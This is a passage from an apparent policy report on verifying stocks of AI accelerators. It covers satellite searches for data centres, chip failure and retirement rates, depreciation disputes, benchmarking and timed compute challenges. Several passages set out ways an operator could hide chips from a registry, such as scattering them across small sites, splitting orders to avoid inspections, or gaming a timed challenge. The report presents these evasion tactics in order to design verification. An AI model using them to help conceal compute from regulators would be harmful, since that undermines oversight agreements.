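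The stock has grown too. Epoch's smuggling report describes 660,000 H100-equivalents as about 3 per cent of the world's total, which implies a total near 22 million at the end of 2025. The estimate for mid-2026 is 24 to 34 million, so a 2 per cent error would amount to 480,000 to 680,000 H100-equivalents.

Outsiders also cannot currently get the error anywhere near as low as 2 per cent. The errors in Epoch AI's sales estimates for different chips should partly cancel out in the total, but probably not enough to bring the error down to 2 per cent. Investigators would need the makers' own records and the foundries' output figures. Even with these, they could notice a smaller site, with 10,000 H100-equivalents out of 15 million, only if they knew production to within 0.07 per cent.

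Matching serial numbers would avoid this problem, except for chips that the factory never reported.

### Data centres in satellite images and permits

Epoch AI runs the most detailed public search for AI data centres. It began in November 2025 with 13 large American sites, which held about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. *AI data centers* reports that the map covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 per cent of capacity by September 2026. On 3 December it covered 46 per cent, and Epoch's site now lists 99 data centres with room for 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. An earlier dataset, behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), had over 500 entries but captured only 10 to 20 per cent of existing capacity. The newer map covers a larger share with fewer entries because a few giant sites now hold more capacity than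 hundreds of older machines.

The 46 per cent is uncertain, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79, because Epoch estimates both the computing power at the sites and the world total. Epoch concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, most of them in the United States, and it says that many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount, so the remainder isn't evidence of concealment.

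The search usually starts with a tip. For example, Epoch's researchers learned from The New York Times that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi. They looked through satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and compared the buildings there with a known Amazon data centre in Indiana. They also find sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in an Ohio business park.

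Cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show land clearing and new buildings. Counting the fans requires commercial images with pixels covering 30 centimetres or less. Epoch sometimes also uses thermal drone images to find out when a site has started running.

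A Huawei site in Inner Mongolia shows how much outsiders can learn without entering. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the first clearing of land to October 2023 and the first working building to June 2025, so the site was visible for 20 months before it ran. Epoch inferred that the building was working from coloured smears over its cooling fans, which spinning fans leave because satellite cameras can record different colours a moment apart. Parked cars were part of the evidence that a later building was working. By August 2026 Epoch estimated the site at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

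Epoch estimates a site's power from the number, type and size of its cooling units. For one building at Google's data centre in Omaha, its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, and the water flow stated in a permit works out at about 212. The model's results were between 77 and 118 per cent of other reference values, such as estimates from known chip numbers. However, Epoch tuned the model on those references, so errors at new sites could be larger. From further analysis, Epoch estimates that 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 100 megawatts would usually be between 71 and 140.

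Misidentifying equipment causes bigger errors. Epoch first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Independent researchers may find it hard to repeat Epoch's image analysis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's published method does not explain in detail how to do it. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a similar model to companies but has not made it public.

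Permits can correct some of these mistakes. For the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, Epoch's six sources on power, including reported figures and its own models, gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147. But many countries don't publish permits online, and an operator that wanted to hide a data centre could describe the building as something else.

### Solar panels missing from the register

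Owners of rooftop solar panels also leave installations off official registers, and researchers can look for these in aerial photographs. A program marks every roof that seems to have panels, and the researchers compare the addresses with the register. The result depends greatly on how they treat the program's mistakes.

In a hypothetical town of 10,000 roofs, 1,000 have solar panels. Owners have registered 900 of these, so the true unregistered share is 10 per cent. The program finds 90 per cent of the panels, but it also mistakes skylights or water heaters for panels on 0.5 per cent of the roofs without panels.

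| Roofs the program marks | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered panels | 810 |
| Unregistered panels | 90 |
| Roofs without panels | 45 |
| Total | 945 |

The register has no entry for 135 of the marked roofs, which suggests a missing share of 14 per cent. Someone has to recheck those roofs and remove the 45 false alarms. That leaves 90 unregistered systems among 900 real ones, or the correct 10 per cent. The program also missed 90 registered systems, so it would be wrong to accuse their owners of claiming panels that don't exist. Old photographs cause similar errors, because a household may have added or removed panels after the flight.

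The calculation gives the right share only if the program is equally good at finding registered and unregistered panels. This is plausible for roofs, where most people who fail to register are probably careless or unaware of the rule. It would be a poor assumption for accelerators. An operator that hides a data centre from the registry will try to hide it from satellites too, so comparing the registry with a list of sites found by satellite would make the registry look more complete than it is.

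Tying a benefit to registration can bring in owners who want that benefit. In Germany, owners are not paid for solar power they feed into the grid until they have entered the system in the national register, and grid operators check entries against their own connection records. The payment rule gives no incentive to an owner who uses all the power at home. Australia's inspections and panel ledger also start from claims for certificates, so they are not designed to find panels for which nobody has claimed certificates. An accelerator registry that offered easier loans would attract operators looking for credit, but it would do little to attract one that was staying below an export threshold. That operator would need another incentive, such as an amnesty with a deadline and a much higher penalty afterwards.

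### Whether a large site could stay hidden

Building a large site in secret would be very difficult. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 100,000 H100s need 140 megawatts, somewhat less than the equipment at Horinger needs. The builders would have to clear land, connect the power and get rid of the heat, all in view of satellites and hundreds of workers. Scher and colleagues expect even sites a tenth of that size to be fairly easy to find.

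Investigators may, however, see a building without recognising that it houses AI chips. Standard Amazon data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet Epoch says that one can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips need more power in less space, but an operator willing to waste space could spread its chips thinly through an ordinary data centre. At Horinger, Epoch leaves out one of the three zones because its cooling looks too weak for AI, which is a sensible guess about a company that isn't trying to deceive anyone. A government trying to hide its chips could also put them in an old factory, where there would be no freshly cleared land to notice.

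Scher and Thiergart advise against relying on the search for secret data centres. They think tracking chips is more reliable, because few companies make them and several data centres can increasingly work together as one. Baker and colleagues also give satellite images a minor role, as a supplement to six stronger approaches, including devices attached to the chips, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies. They conclude, in a working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed, that governments could eventually become confident that no large site was hidden. Methods that depend on people could offer some assurance with little preparation, but most technical ones still need substantial development.

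A government with its own satellites and informants would probably find a newly built site with 100,000 chips, though a lender or a private researcher might miss it. A site with fewer than about 10,000 chips in an ordinary commercial building could stay hidden for years unless somebody traced the chips or revealed the site.

### Many small sites instead of one

An operator could split the 300,000 missing chips among 60 sites of 5,000. Each would need about 7 megawatts, too little to stand out among factories and ordinary data centres. Scher and Thiergart say that sites of about this size could jointly train a large AI model, and conclude that governments may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

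Scattering the chips makes investigators more likely to find some of them but less likely to find most of them. If each of the 60 sites has a 5 per cent chance of discovery, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95 per cent. On average, however, investigators would find only three sites, with 15,000 of the 300,000 chips. If the records include serial numbers, investigators could trace the chips at the first site to a supplier and ask where its other deliveries went. Epoch's smuggling report similarly notes that catching repeat offenders can reveal their earlier transactions.

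Small purchases also attract less attention. According to the same report, a broker known as William arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company, and the order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia's staff. Splitting it into sixty orders of $2 million each might have avoided the visit.

The size threshold in an agreement determines how much of this matters. Baker and colleagues set theirs at thousands of advanced chips used for several months, but say that hundreds of thousands might be more practical. They count scattered chips as one cluster if a single organisation controls them, so the 60 sites would still break the rule. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents and combines supply-chain records, intelligence, power-use monitoring, short-notice inspections and informants to find clusters above it.

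The threshold is low because the draft limits the training of any one AI model to 10²⁴ operations. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about two and a half years to reach that limit, while a site of 5,000 would take about three days. But 300,000 missing chips could form 18,750 groups of 16, each drawing about 22 kilowatts. Satellites could not pick out such small groups, and inspectors could not visit every building with that much power, so the search would have to rely on the chipmakers' sales records.

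## Assumptions about failure, wear and retirement

Sales records show how many chips an operator received, but not how many it still has. Some chips burn out, technicians scrap others, and operators clear whole halls to make room for newer models. A registry can record what is left by recounting the chips every year. Otherwise, it has to rely on the losses operators report or assume that a certain share of the chips is lost each year.

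That share can include three kinds of chip. Some have failed permanently. Others run more slowly, because of a fault or because the operator has lowered their power limit. Operators also withdraw working chips when newer ones would earn more from the same electricity. Only permanent failure removes a chip from the world's stock. A slower chip still counts as one chip, although it delivers less computing, and a withdrawn chip may be running in another operator's data centre a month later.

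### The survival formula

If a fleet loses the same share of its chips every year:

remaining chips = N × (1 − r)ᵗ

Suppose a registry starts with 100,000 chips and applies an assumed loss of 5 per cent a year. After four years it will show 100,000 × 0.95⁴ = 81,451 chips. If the true loss is 2 per cent a year, 100,000 × 0.98⁴ = 92,237 remain, so 10,786 working chips are missing from the registry. The operator could sell them to a smuggler or run them in an undeclared hall, and a declaration of 81,451 chips would still match the registry.

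If the registry instead assumes a loss of 2 per cent when the true loss is 5 per cent, the error is just as large. It will list 10,786 chips that no longer work, and a lender might accept them as collateral. No single rate is cautious for every purpose, because an authority enforcing an upper limit should assume that few chips have failed, while a lender should assume that many have.

The registry has to apply the formula separately to each year's purchases. If an operator bought 10,000 chips four years ago and 90,000 last year, the two rates give totals of 93,645 and 97,424, a gap of only 3,779. Most fleets are young now. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, calculates that when the installed base grows by 50 per cent a year, 61 per cent of the chips are at most two years old. While that growth lasts, a wrong rate causes less error, but because the fleets are young, there is also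 little evidence on how today's chips fare at six years old.

### Why an interruption is not a lost chip

The most quoted failure figures come from Meta's training of its language model Llama 3 in 2024. Over 54 days on 16,384 H100s, the job stopped 466 times, and 419 of the stops were unplanned, according to 3DTested's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures*. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of these and faults in their high-bandwidth memory another 72. Scaled up to a year, the two together give:

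220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 = 9.1 per cent

Meta counted interruptions to a training job, but people often repeat the figure as a 9 per cent annual failure rate, as Zeoli points out. At that rate, only about 68 per cent of the chips would survive four years. Thousands of chips work in step on a training job, so a fault in one can stop them all, and that chip may be fine after a restart. Only three of the interruptions needed much manual work, but the automatic system could have set faulty servers aside for later repair, so the log does not show how many chips Meta had to scrap.

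A memory error can crash a job without ruining the chip. When an H100 finds an error it cannot correct, the job usually crashes, and at the next reset the chip replaces the faulty row of memory cells with a spare. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes one such error on Delta, a research computer at the University of Illinois. The server was out of service for 19 hours while staff cleared its jobs and reset the chip. A chip usually needs replacing only if it runs out of spare rows or keeps producing errors.

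Delta's records are the best evidence on permanent losses, because they list replacements as well as errors. Its 448 A100s had 14,821 critical errors in 895 days, and staff replaced four chips, or one for about every 3,700 errors. Its 608 H100s had 1,821 critical errors in 146 days, and staff replaced two chips, or one for about every 900 errors. The yearly replacement rates were 0.36 per cent for the A100s and 0.82 per cent for the H100s. Delta's chips were busy only about half the time, so a commercial fleet under heavier load could lose more.

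The share of failures that a restart can fix varies widely. *Leto* (2026) cites reports from two operators. At ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent of failures across 19 large training jobs, while a study of 256 GPUs put the share at 73 per cent. Not all of the remaining failures at ByteDance meant a lost chip, since many faults need only a reset or a repair.

### What other fleets have recorded

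The longest record comes from Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran from 2012 to 2019. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020) follows individual GPUs through more than 100,000 years of combined operation. It uses survival analysis, a method from medical research that can include GPUs still working when the study ends. Reliability depended strongly on how well each GPU shed heat. *SSH-Net* (2026), a reanalysis of 19,319 units, finds that units in the top cage of each cabinet were less reliable than units in the bottom cage.

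Of the 19,319 units, 1,127 first failed by losing contact with their server and 3,093 by a double-bit error, in which two bits of the same memory word are wrong. This is roughly four first failures per 100 GPU-years. Not all of these failures were permanent, because a Titan GPU could return to service and fail again.

Titan's successor, Summit, had far fewer such errors. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, 2024) reports 295 double-bit errors between January 2020 and May 2022, on only 112 of Summit's 27,756 V100s. One GPU had about 31 of them. Thirty-three GPUs had more than one, and Oak Ridge took 11 of those out of use. Counting each error as a lost chip would give 295 losses, more than twice the number of GPUs that had any such error.

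*DumpsterCluster* (2026) tracks 128 used V100 GPUs over a year and gives a device failure rate of 6.25 per cent. That rate counts eight failed devices, of which five were CPUs, two were network cards and one was a GPU. The failure rate for GPUs alone was therefore 1 in 128, or 0.8 per cent.

| Fleet | Chips and period | Events counted | Events per 100 chips a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan | 19,319 GPUs, 2012–2019 | First failures | About 4 |
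| Summit | 27,756 V100s, 2.4 years | GPUs with a double-bit error | 0.17 |
| Llama 3 training | 16,384 H100s, 54 days | Interruptions from GPUs and their memory | 9.1 |
| Delta | 448 A100s, 895 days | Replacements | 0.36 |
| Delta | 608 H100s, 146 days | Replacements | 0.82 |
| Second-hand cluster | 128 V100s, 1 year | GPU hardware failures | 0.78 |

*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a much higher rate from IBM, whose AI clusters had hardware failures at 2 to 5 per cent a month. That figure covers hardware in general, and many of the failures needed a repair by the vendor, after which the machine could presumably go back to work. Counting every failure as a permanently lost chip would therefore probably overstate the losses, leaving only 9 to 38 per cent of the fleet after four years.

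The evidence suggests that permanent losses are nearer 1 per cent a year than 5, at least for the first few years, but it rests on very few lost chips. Two H100s failed on Delta in 146 days, a yearly rate of 0.82 per cent. One more failure would have raised the rate to 1.23 per cent. With so few failures, the data fit any true rate from about 0.1 to 3 per cent. At those rates, between 88,500 and 99,600 of 100,000 H100s would remain after four years.

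Scaling up a short run also assumes that the rest of the year will be like the weeks measured. New hardware often has faults that engineers later fix. Meta's *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that the rate of training failures on the company's new AMD chips has more than halved from its peak. A yearly failure estimate based on the peak rate would therefore be more than twice one based on the current rate.

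Failure rates soon go out of date for the same reason. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a more recent job on about 32,000 GPUs. The GPUs and their memory caused roughly a third of these. If each server held eight GPUs, they caused about 3.3 interruptions per 100 GPUs a year, compared with 9.1 in the Llama 3 log. Memory had replaced faulty computing circuits as the leading cause of interruptions, and the circuits had dropped to fourth.

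### Working chips that operators withdraw

Cloud companies have retired several generations of GPU that still worked. According to Zeoli, Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch, and Microsoft's Azure had already retired the V100 eight years after its launch. Software support can end at about the same age. Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from its main programming software in August 2025, eight years after launch.

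An operator has a reason to keep a chip for as long as the rent exceeds the cost of running it. Zeoli puts the A100's rent at $1.02 to $1.58 an hour, down from $4.10 in 2020, and its running cost at about $0.40, which leaves a margin of at least 60 cents an hour. The neocloud CoreWeave signed a contract in August 2026 to rent out A100s until 2029. At a site with no spare electricity, an operator may replace chips that are still profitable if newer ones would earn more from the same power.

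The survival formula describes withdrawals badly. A fleet of 100,000 chips might lose 2 per cent a year for seven years and then lose its remaining 86,813 in one month, when the operator refits the building. A constant yearly rate averaged over the whole period would be too high before the refit and far too low during it.

Withdrawn chips can also be used elsewhere. The builders of the second-hand cluster bought V100 GPUs for about $60 each and used them to run Llama models with 70 billion parameters. If a registry had deleted those GPUs when their first owner withdrew them, it would have omitted working accelerators just as they changed hands. A registry should record such a chip as withdrawn, with its location, until somebody buys or destroys it.

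### The dispute over useful life

Company accounts contain another figure for how long chips last. When a company buys a server, it spreads the price over the machine's expected useful life:

yearly expense = price ÷ useful life

An H100 that costs $40,000 with its share of the server and network adds $6,667 a year to expenses if depreciated over six years, or $13,333 if depreciated over three, so assuming a longer life raises the profits a company reports today. Large cloud companies moved from three or four years to five or six, according to Dr. Web's *Die KI-Bilanzlüge*, although Amazon went back from six to five. *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026) reports from Meta's accounts that the company chose 5.5 years from January 2025, which cut that year's depreciation by $2.92 billion.

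The best-known critic, the investor Michael Burry, argues that Nvidia releases new chips so quickly that old ones lose their value well before companies have written them off. He estimates that the industry will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Some critics go further and say that heavily used GPUs physically last only one to three years. Zeoli traces that claim to a single 2024 post quoting an unnamed Alphabet architect. Alphabet's head of infrastructure has since said that seven- and eight-year-old TPUs are running at full utilisation.

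Rents have so far gone against Burry's prediction. In Zeoli's figures, one-year contracts for an H100 fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025 but had risen back to $2.35 by March 2026. In *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, Duprey (2026) reports that Carmen Li, who runs the price-data company Silicon Data, said rents for some older GPUs were rising. Mark Zuckerberg said in October 2026 that an H100 was worth more than a year earlier and that Meta would probably keep using its GPUs after writing them off.

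Burry replies that the rents reflect a shortage of memory and electricity, and will fall once the shortage eases. He also objects to a chart Nvidia used to show that its chips hold their value. According to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Warns Nvidia, AI Infrastructure Expansion Mirroring 1960s Computer Leasing Bubble*, he says the chart projects rental income over an assumed eight-year life and contains no resale prices. His objection is fair, because a forecast that assumes eight years of income cannot show that a chip will earn for eight years. Both sides have a financial interest in the dispute, since Nvidia wants to sell chips and Burry has bet on a fall in its share price.

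His historical comparison is probably more useful to a registry than he intended. In the late 1960s, leasing companies wrote off IBM mainframes over eight years, while IBM used four. The machines lasted, but rents collapsed when IBM launched its next generation, and the leasing companies' shares had lost about 80 per cent by 1970. The collapse in rents mattered to investors, who needed to know what the mainframes would earn, but a count of the mainframes would still have found them all.

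Burry could therefore be right about profits even if no chip had failed. If two operators each bought 10,000 H100s in 2023, and one wrote them off over four years and the other over six, the first would value its chips at nothing in 2027 and the second at a third of their purchase price. Both might still have 9,700 working chips. Meta's change to the accounting life of its hardware likewise did not alter the number of chips in its data centres.

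The two lives also start at different times. A company starts depreciating a chip only when it puts the chip into service, as Burry points out in Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Warns Hyperscalers Are Hiding $3 Trillion In AI Liabilities*. After a year in a warehouse, a chip is a year old in the registry but new in the accounts. An auditor can use the accounts to find purchases and disposals, but should ignore the depreciation schedule when estimating how many chips remain.

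### Assumed decline in solar schemes

Solar schemes face a similar problem when they forecast output or credit it without a meter. A common assumption is that panels lose about 0.5 per cent of their output each year. At that rate, a plant that earned 1,000 certificates in its first year would earn 928 in its sixteenth.

Measured rates vary far more than a fixed assumption suggests. *Photovoltaic Module Degradation* notes that some researchers consider long-term decline negligible, while others report more than 4 per cent a year. At 4 per cent, the same plant would earn only 542 certificates after 15 years. Panels can also lose 1 to 3 per cent when first exposed to sunlight, which a steady yearly rate leaves out.

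Massachusetts DOER, the state's energy department, used 16 years of production records in its *Minimum Standard Calculations* to check the average capacity factor it assumes for solar systems, which is the share of their maximum output that they actually produce. The recalculated figure was 12.96 per cent, or about 1,135 megawatt-hours a year for each megawatt of panels. If the department had assumed 14 per cent, it would have expected 1,226 megawatt-hours, about 8 per cent too many. It used the new figure to forecast how many certificates solar systems would earn in 2027, and the forecast helps to set how many certificates electricity suppliers must obtain.

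The recalculated factor combines the effects of shade, breakdowns and ageing, so it corrects the forecast without showing how fast panels decline. That is enough to forecast the total, but it would not reveal a fault in any one system. Deeming has the same weakness. Some systems in Maryland and Washington, DC receive certificates based on estimated production and need not report what they generate, according to Sol Systems' *What are production estimates?*.

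An accelerator registry should adopt the recalculation but not the 0.5 per cent, because a survival rate has to reflect how many chips are gone altogether. The solar figure describes a gradual loss of output, and a panel that has lost 7 per cent of its output is still one panel.

### Rules for removing chips from the record

A registry should permanently delete a chip's entry only after receiving proof that the chip was destroyed, as in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. It could require an independent recycler to match each chip to its entry, crush it in front of a witness or camera, and sign a record of the date and method. The registry would reject any later response signed with that chip's cryptographic key. Many dead chips cannot be identified electronically, so the recycler would have to read the markings on the package, and the maker could examine a random sample before destruction.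 Until its destruction is proven, a chip should stay on the record as "not working".

Repairs need a rule for matching the chips returned to the maker with the replacements it sends. Suppose an operator reports returning 500 H100s and receiving 500 new ones. If the maker confirms sending 500 but received only 430, the operator may still have 70 chips that it claims to have returned. The maker should therefore confirm the serial numbers of both the old chip and its replacement. If the maker repairs the old chip and sells it to another customer, the chip keeps its identity and gets a new holder.

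Where a registry still has to assume a failure rate, it should set one for each chip model and, if possible, each production batch. For example, Titan's operators had to rework the GPUs' mechanical assembly twice and their circuit boards once, and *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) analyses the older batch alone to avoid large errors. Operators already have the data for better rates. Meta, for instance, tracks hardware swaps separately from training failures. If operators reported swaps for 100,000 chips of one model and 1,000 failed permanently in a year, the registry could estimate that model's annual failure rate to within about 0.06 percentage points, far more precisely than Delta's two failures allow.

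Recounts keep the remaining error from growing. If an operator loses 2 per cent of its 100,000 chips a year but the estimate assumes 5 per cent, then without a recount the estimate will be 3,000 chips too low after one year, 5,790 after two and 10,786 after four. Software can do much of the counting. Titan's operators recorded serial numbers in regular inventory runs, according to *The Use of Variational Inference for Lifetime Data with Spatial Correlations* (2025), and Summit's servers logged the serial numbers of their GPUs at every restart. An outside auditor would still have to check that such a log was genuine.

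A recount need not cover every chip either. If auditors picked 1,000 of the original 100,000 at random and found 922 still working, they could put the number of survivors between about 90,500 and 93,900. That is precise enough to reject the registry's figure of 81,451. They could then replace the assumed rate with a measured one:

r = 1 − (surviving share)^(1/t)

If the surviving share is 0.922 after four years, r is 2 per cent. The registry would use that rate until the next count, but only for chips of the same model and a similar age.

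## Measuring the computing that accelerators deliver

A recount can show that 9,200 of an operator's 10,000 chips still work. A customer who pays for computing also needs to know how much of it those chips deliver, which depends on how fast they run and how often they are idle.

### From nameplate capacity to delivered output

delivered output = number of chips × peak performance × share of time available × utilisation × duration

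Availability is the share of the period in which the chips are functioning and ready for jobs. Utilisation is the number of operations they perform while available, divided by the number they would perform at peak speed in the same time. It falls when chips have no jobs to run or are waiting for data.

This example covers a site with 10,000 H100s over 30 days, or 2.592 million seconds. Each chip has a peak of 1,975 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The example assumes that the chips are available 95 per cent of the time and that utilisation is 40 per cent.

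| Quantity | Calculation | 8-bit operations in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Nameplate | 10,000 × 1.975 × 10¹⁵ × 2,592,000 | 5.12 × 10²⁵ |
| After downtime | × 0.95 | 4.86 × 10²⁵ |
| Delivered output | × 0.40 | 1.95 × 10²⁵ |

Nameplate capacity overstates the output 2.6 times. The site delivers what 3,800 chips would if they ran at peak speed without a break.

Utilisation accounts for most of the difference between the nameplate figure and the output, and it is the factor outsiders know least about. Baker and colleagues give a range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. For this site, the nameplate figure would be 1.2 times the output at 90 per cent utilisation and 105 times at 1 per cent.

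Output alone is therefore not enough to determine how many chips an operator has. A site with 5,000 H100s at 80 per cent utilisation would deliver the same amount of computing as the site in the table.

### Benchmarks and differences between chips

A benchmark is a known task that an auditor times. Multiplying two large grids of numbers, called matrices, is a suitable task because AI models spend most of their operations on it. For two square matrices with n rows each:

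operations = 2 × n³

With n = 16,384, this comes to 8.8 trillion operations. An H100 performs at most about 988 trillion 16-bit operations a second, half its 8-bit rate, so it needs at least 8.9 milliseconds. If the auditor measures 12 milliseconds, the chip ran at 733 trillion operations a second, or 74 per cent of its peak. An H20 would need at least 59 milliseconds, so an operator could hardly pass one off as an H100. The auditor checks that a chip is fast enough, whereas laboratories that test chips under the January 2026 US rule check only that they are not too powerful.

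Chips of the same model differ by much less than that. Wei, Pradeep and Bhatele (2026), in *The Case of the Elusive Application Performance on Production GPU Supercomputers*, timed matrix multiplications on two American research computers, Perlmutter and Frontier, over about four months. Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, timed them on more than 20,000 chips in Meta's data centres, covering Nvidia models from the V100 to the H200.

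| Chips tested | Difference between chips of one model | Variation of one chip over time |
|---|---|---|
| A100s with 40 GB of memory, Perlmutter | About 12%, without outliers | Within 2.5% |
| A100s with 80 GB of memory, Perlmutter | About 5%, without outliers | Within 2.5% |
| AMD MI250Xs, Frontier | Up to 15% | Up to 12% |
| Nvidia chips at Meta | 1.6% to 14% | 1% to 6.5% |

With the outliers included, Perlmutter's A100s differed by up to 28 per cent. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (Sinha, Guliani and colleagues, 2022) had earlier found similar variation in five other research clusters, with an average of 8 per cent and a maximum of 22. A few chips took up to 1.5 times as long as the median.

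Heat explains part of the spread. A chip slows its clock when it gets too hot or draws too much power, and some chips reach that point sooner because of small differences in manufacturing or cooling. In one of Golden and colleagues' tests, software temperature limits accounted for 76 per cent of the changes in clock speed. A benchmark that lasts a few seconds could finish before the chip has warmed up, and so overstate the speed it can sustain. *GEM* (2026), which reports tests on Amazon's Trainium, AMD's MI300X and Nvidia's L40, finds that chips in the same server differed more as the load grew. An auditor should therefore use a heavy task and run it until the temperature settles.

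*GEM* found that the same chips stayed fastest and slowest whatever the load. An operator can learn which chips are fast and offer those for testing, so the auditor has to pick the chips at random. Testing about 60 chips is enough to estimate a fleet's average speed to within 1 per cent, if the standard deviation between chips is 4 per cent. An operator could also give its slowest chips to one customer. If these were 12 per cent slower than the rest, a customer who rented 1,000 of them would get only as much computing as 880 of the other chips would deliver.

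Testing every chip would show who got the slow ones. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) says this takes a lot of time and labour in clusters with thousands of chips, but needs to be done only once because a chip's relative speed stays the same. That assumption holds well for Perlmutter's A100s and less well for Frontier's chips, some of which ran up to 12 per cent below their own best speed.

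### When a whole job runs slowly

Customers often rent hundreds of chips for a single job, and an auditor may want to time the whole job. The result depends heavily on the network. Wei and colleagues repeatedly ran the same programs on 64 servers with four accelerators each. A language-model training job on Perlmutter took up to 1.4 times its best time, and a program that recognises extreme weather took up to 2.6 times its best time on Frontier, or 3.2 times in the worst cases.

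If a job took 1.4 times as long as expected and an auditor blamed missing chips, the auditor would conclude that 29 per cent of them were absent, even though all 256 were running. Calculation took almost the same time in fast and slow runs. The chips mostly lost time exchanging results, and one such exchange took up to 24 times as long in the slowest runs of the weather program as in the fastest. Other users' jobs on the same network caused part of the delay. One physics program on Perlmutter slowed by at least 7 per cent whenever a few heavy users together occupied more than 300 servers. On Frontier, the same program's timings became much steadier after a network software update in January 2025, with no change to the chips.

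Wei and colleagues found almost no connection between a job's running time and the number of slow chips it used. Golden and colleagues found that a single slow chip could lengthen a training job's slower steps by 7 to 18 per cent, depending on which part of the model it handled. The results probably differ because the slow chip in the second study was much slower. It ran at 1,200 megahertz, about 60 per cent of the highest speed in Meta's fleet, while a typical slow chip on Perlmutter was only several per cent behind, a gap that variation in network performance would easily hide.

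Tests of rented GPUs also suggest that the surrounding system affects performance. SiliconANGLE's *Seeking the Holy Grail* (2026) describes more than a thousand runs of SiliconMark, a benchmark from Silicon Data, in which identical accelerators performed very differently at different cloud companies. It attributes this to cooling, networks and software rather than to the chips, but gives no figures for the differences. Silicon Data sells these measurements and price data, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that it has raised money to expand both products and work more closely with cloud providers and exchanges. Silicon Data therefore gains if buyers believe that rented GPUs vary a lot, and it wants business from the companies it tests. The 2026 article also reads like an advertisement for one cloud company, Lambda, whose more variable results it presents as a sign of flexibility. The article's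 general conclusion still fits the Perlmutter and Frontier results for large jobs.

A lender should benchmark individual chips, because those are what it would sell if the operator defaulted. A customer should time a large job on the machines it intends to rent. Neither test measures how much computing the operator delivers in an ordinary month, when no auditor is present and half the chips may be idle.

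### Timed challenges

Benchmarking a sample doesn't count the fleet. For that, an auditor can set a task so large that only the declared number of chips could finish it before a deadline. The work and the deadline give a minimum:

minimum number of chips = work ÷ (deadline × fastest speed a chip can reach)

Suppose an operator declares 10,000 H100s, each averaging 700 trillion 16-bit operations a second in the benchmark. The auditor sets a task of 4.2 × 10²¹ operations, which would take those chips exactly ten minutes, and allows ten and a half to cover small delays. If the fastest H100s reach 740 trillion operations a second, an operator that meets the deadline must have used at least 9,009 chips. An operator with only 8,000 of the fastest chips would need nearly twelve minutes.

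A tighter deadline would narrow the gap between 9,009 and 10,000, but one slow switch could then make an honest operator's complete fleet fail. The gap has to be wider when the chips vary more.

The result never sets an upper limit on an operator's capacity. An operator with 13,000 chips can run the task on 10,000 and keep the other 3,000 on a customer's job, or deliberately work slowly so that 10,000 chips look like 5,000. Like attestation, the test therefore helps a bank checking its collateral but not an authority enforcing a maximum.

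The auditor has to make the task unpredictable, or the operator could prepare the answers in advance. The auditor must also rule out shortcuts, such as using 4-bit numbers where the task calls for 16-bit ones. Checking the answers takes much less computation than producing them. To check a claimed product C of two matrices A and B, the auditor picks a random column of numbers r, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the outcome with C times r. With 16,384 rows, this takes about 5,500 times fewer operations than the multiplication itself. One check can miss a wrong answer, but several are very unlikely to all miss it. The comparison is exact only for whole numbers, because rounding makes the results differ slightly even when the operator has done the work correctly.

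A correct answer shows how much computing took place, but not which chips did it or where. An operator that declared 10,000 chips could pass with 5,000 newer ones that are twice as fast, or with 10,000 rented elsewhere for the morning. Attestation can identify the chips that took part, and inspectors at the site can watch its electricity meter.

A challenge that runs for ten and a half minutes on 10,000 chips uses 1,750 chip-hours, which costs the operator about $4,100 in lost rent at the March 2026 rate of $2.35 per chip-hour. If saving and restarting customers' jobs takes another half an hour, the total rises to 6,750 chip-hours, or nearly $16,000. That is under 0.1 per cent of the site's chip-hours in a month, so the operator could afford a monthly challenge but not an hourly one. The operator might prefer to test one hall at a time, but it could then send every hall's task to the same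 chips unless the auditor also checked the chips' identities.

### What a power reading can rule out

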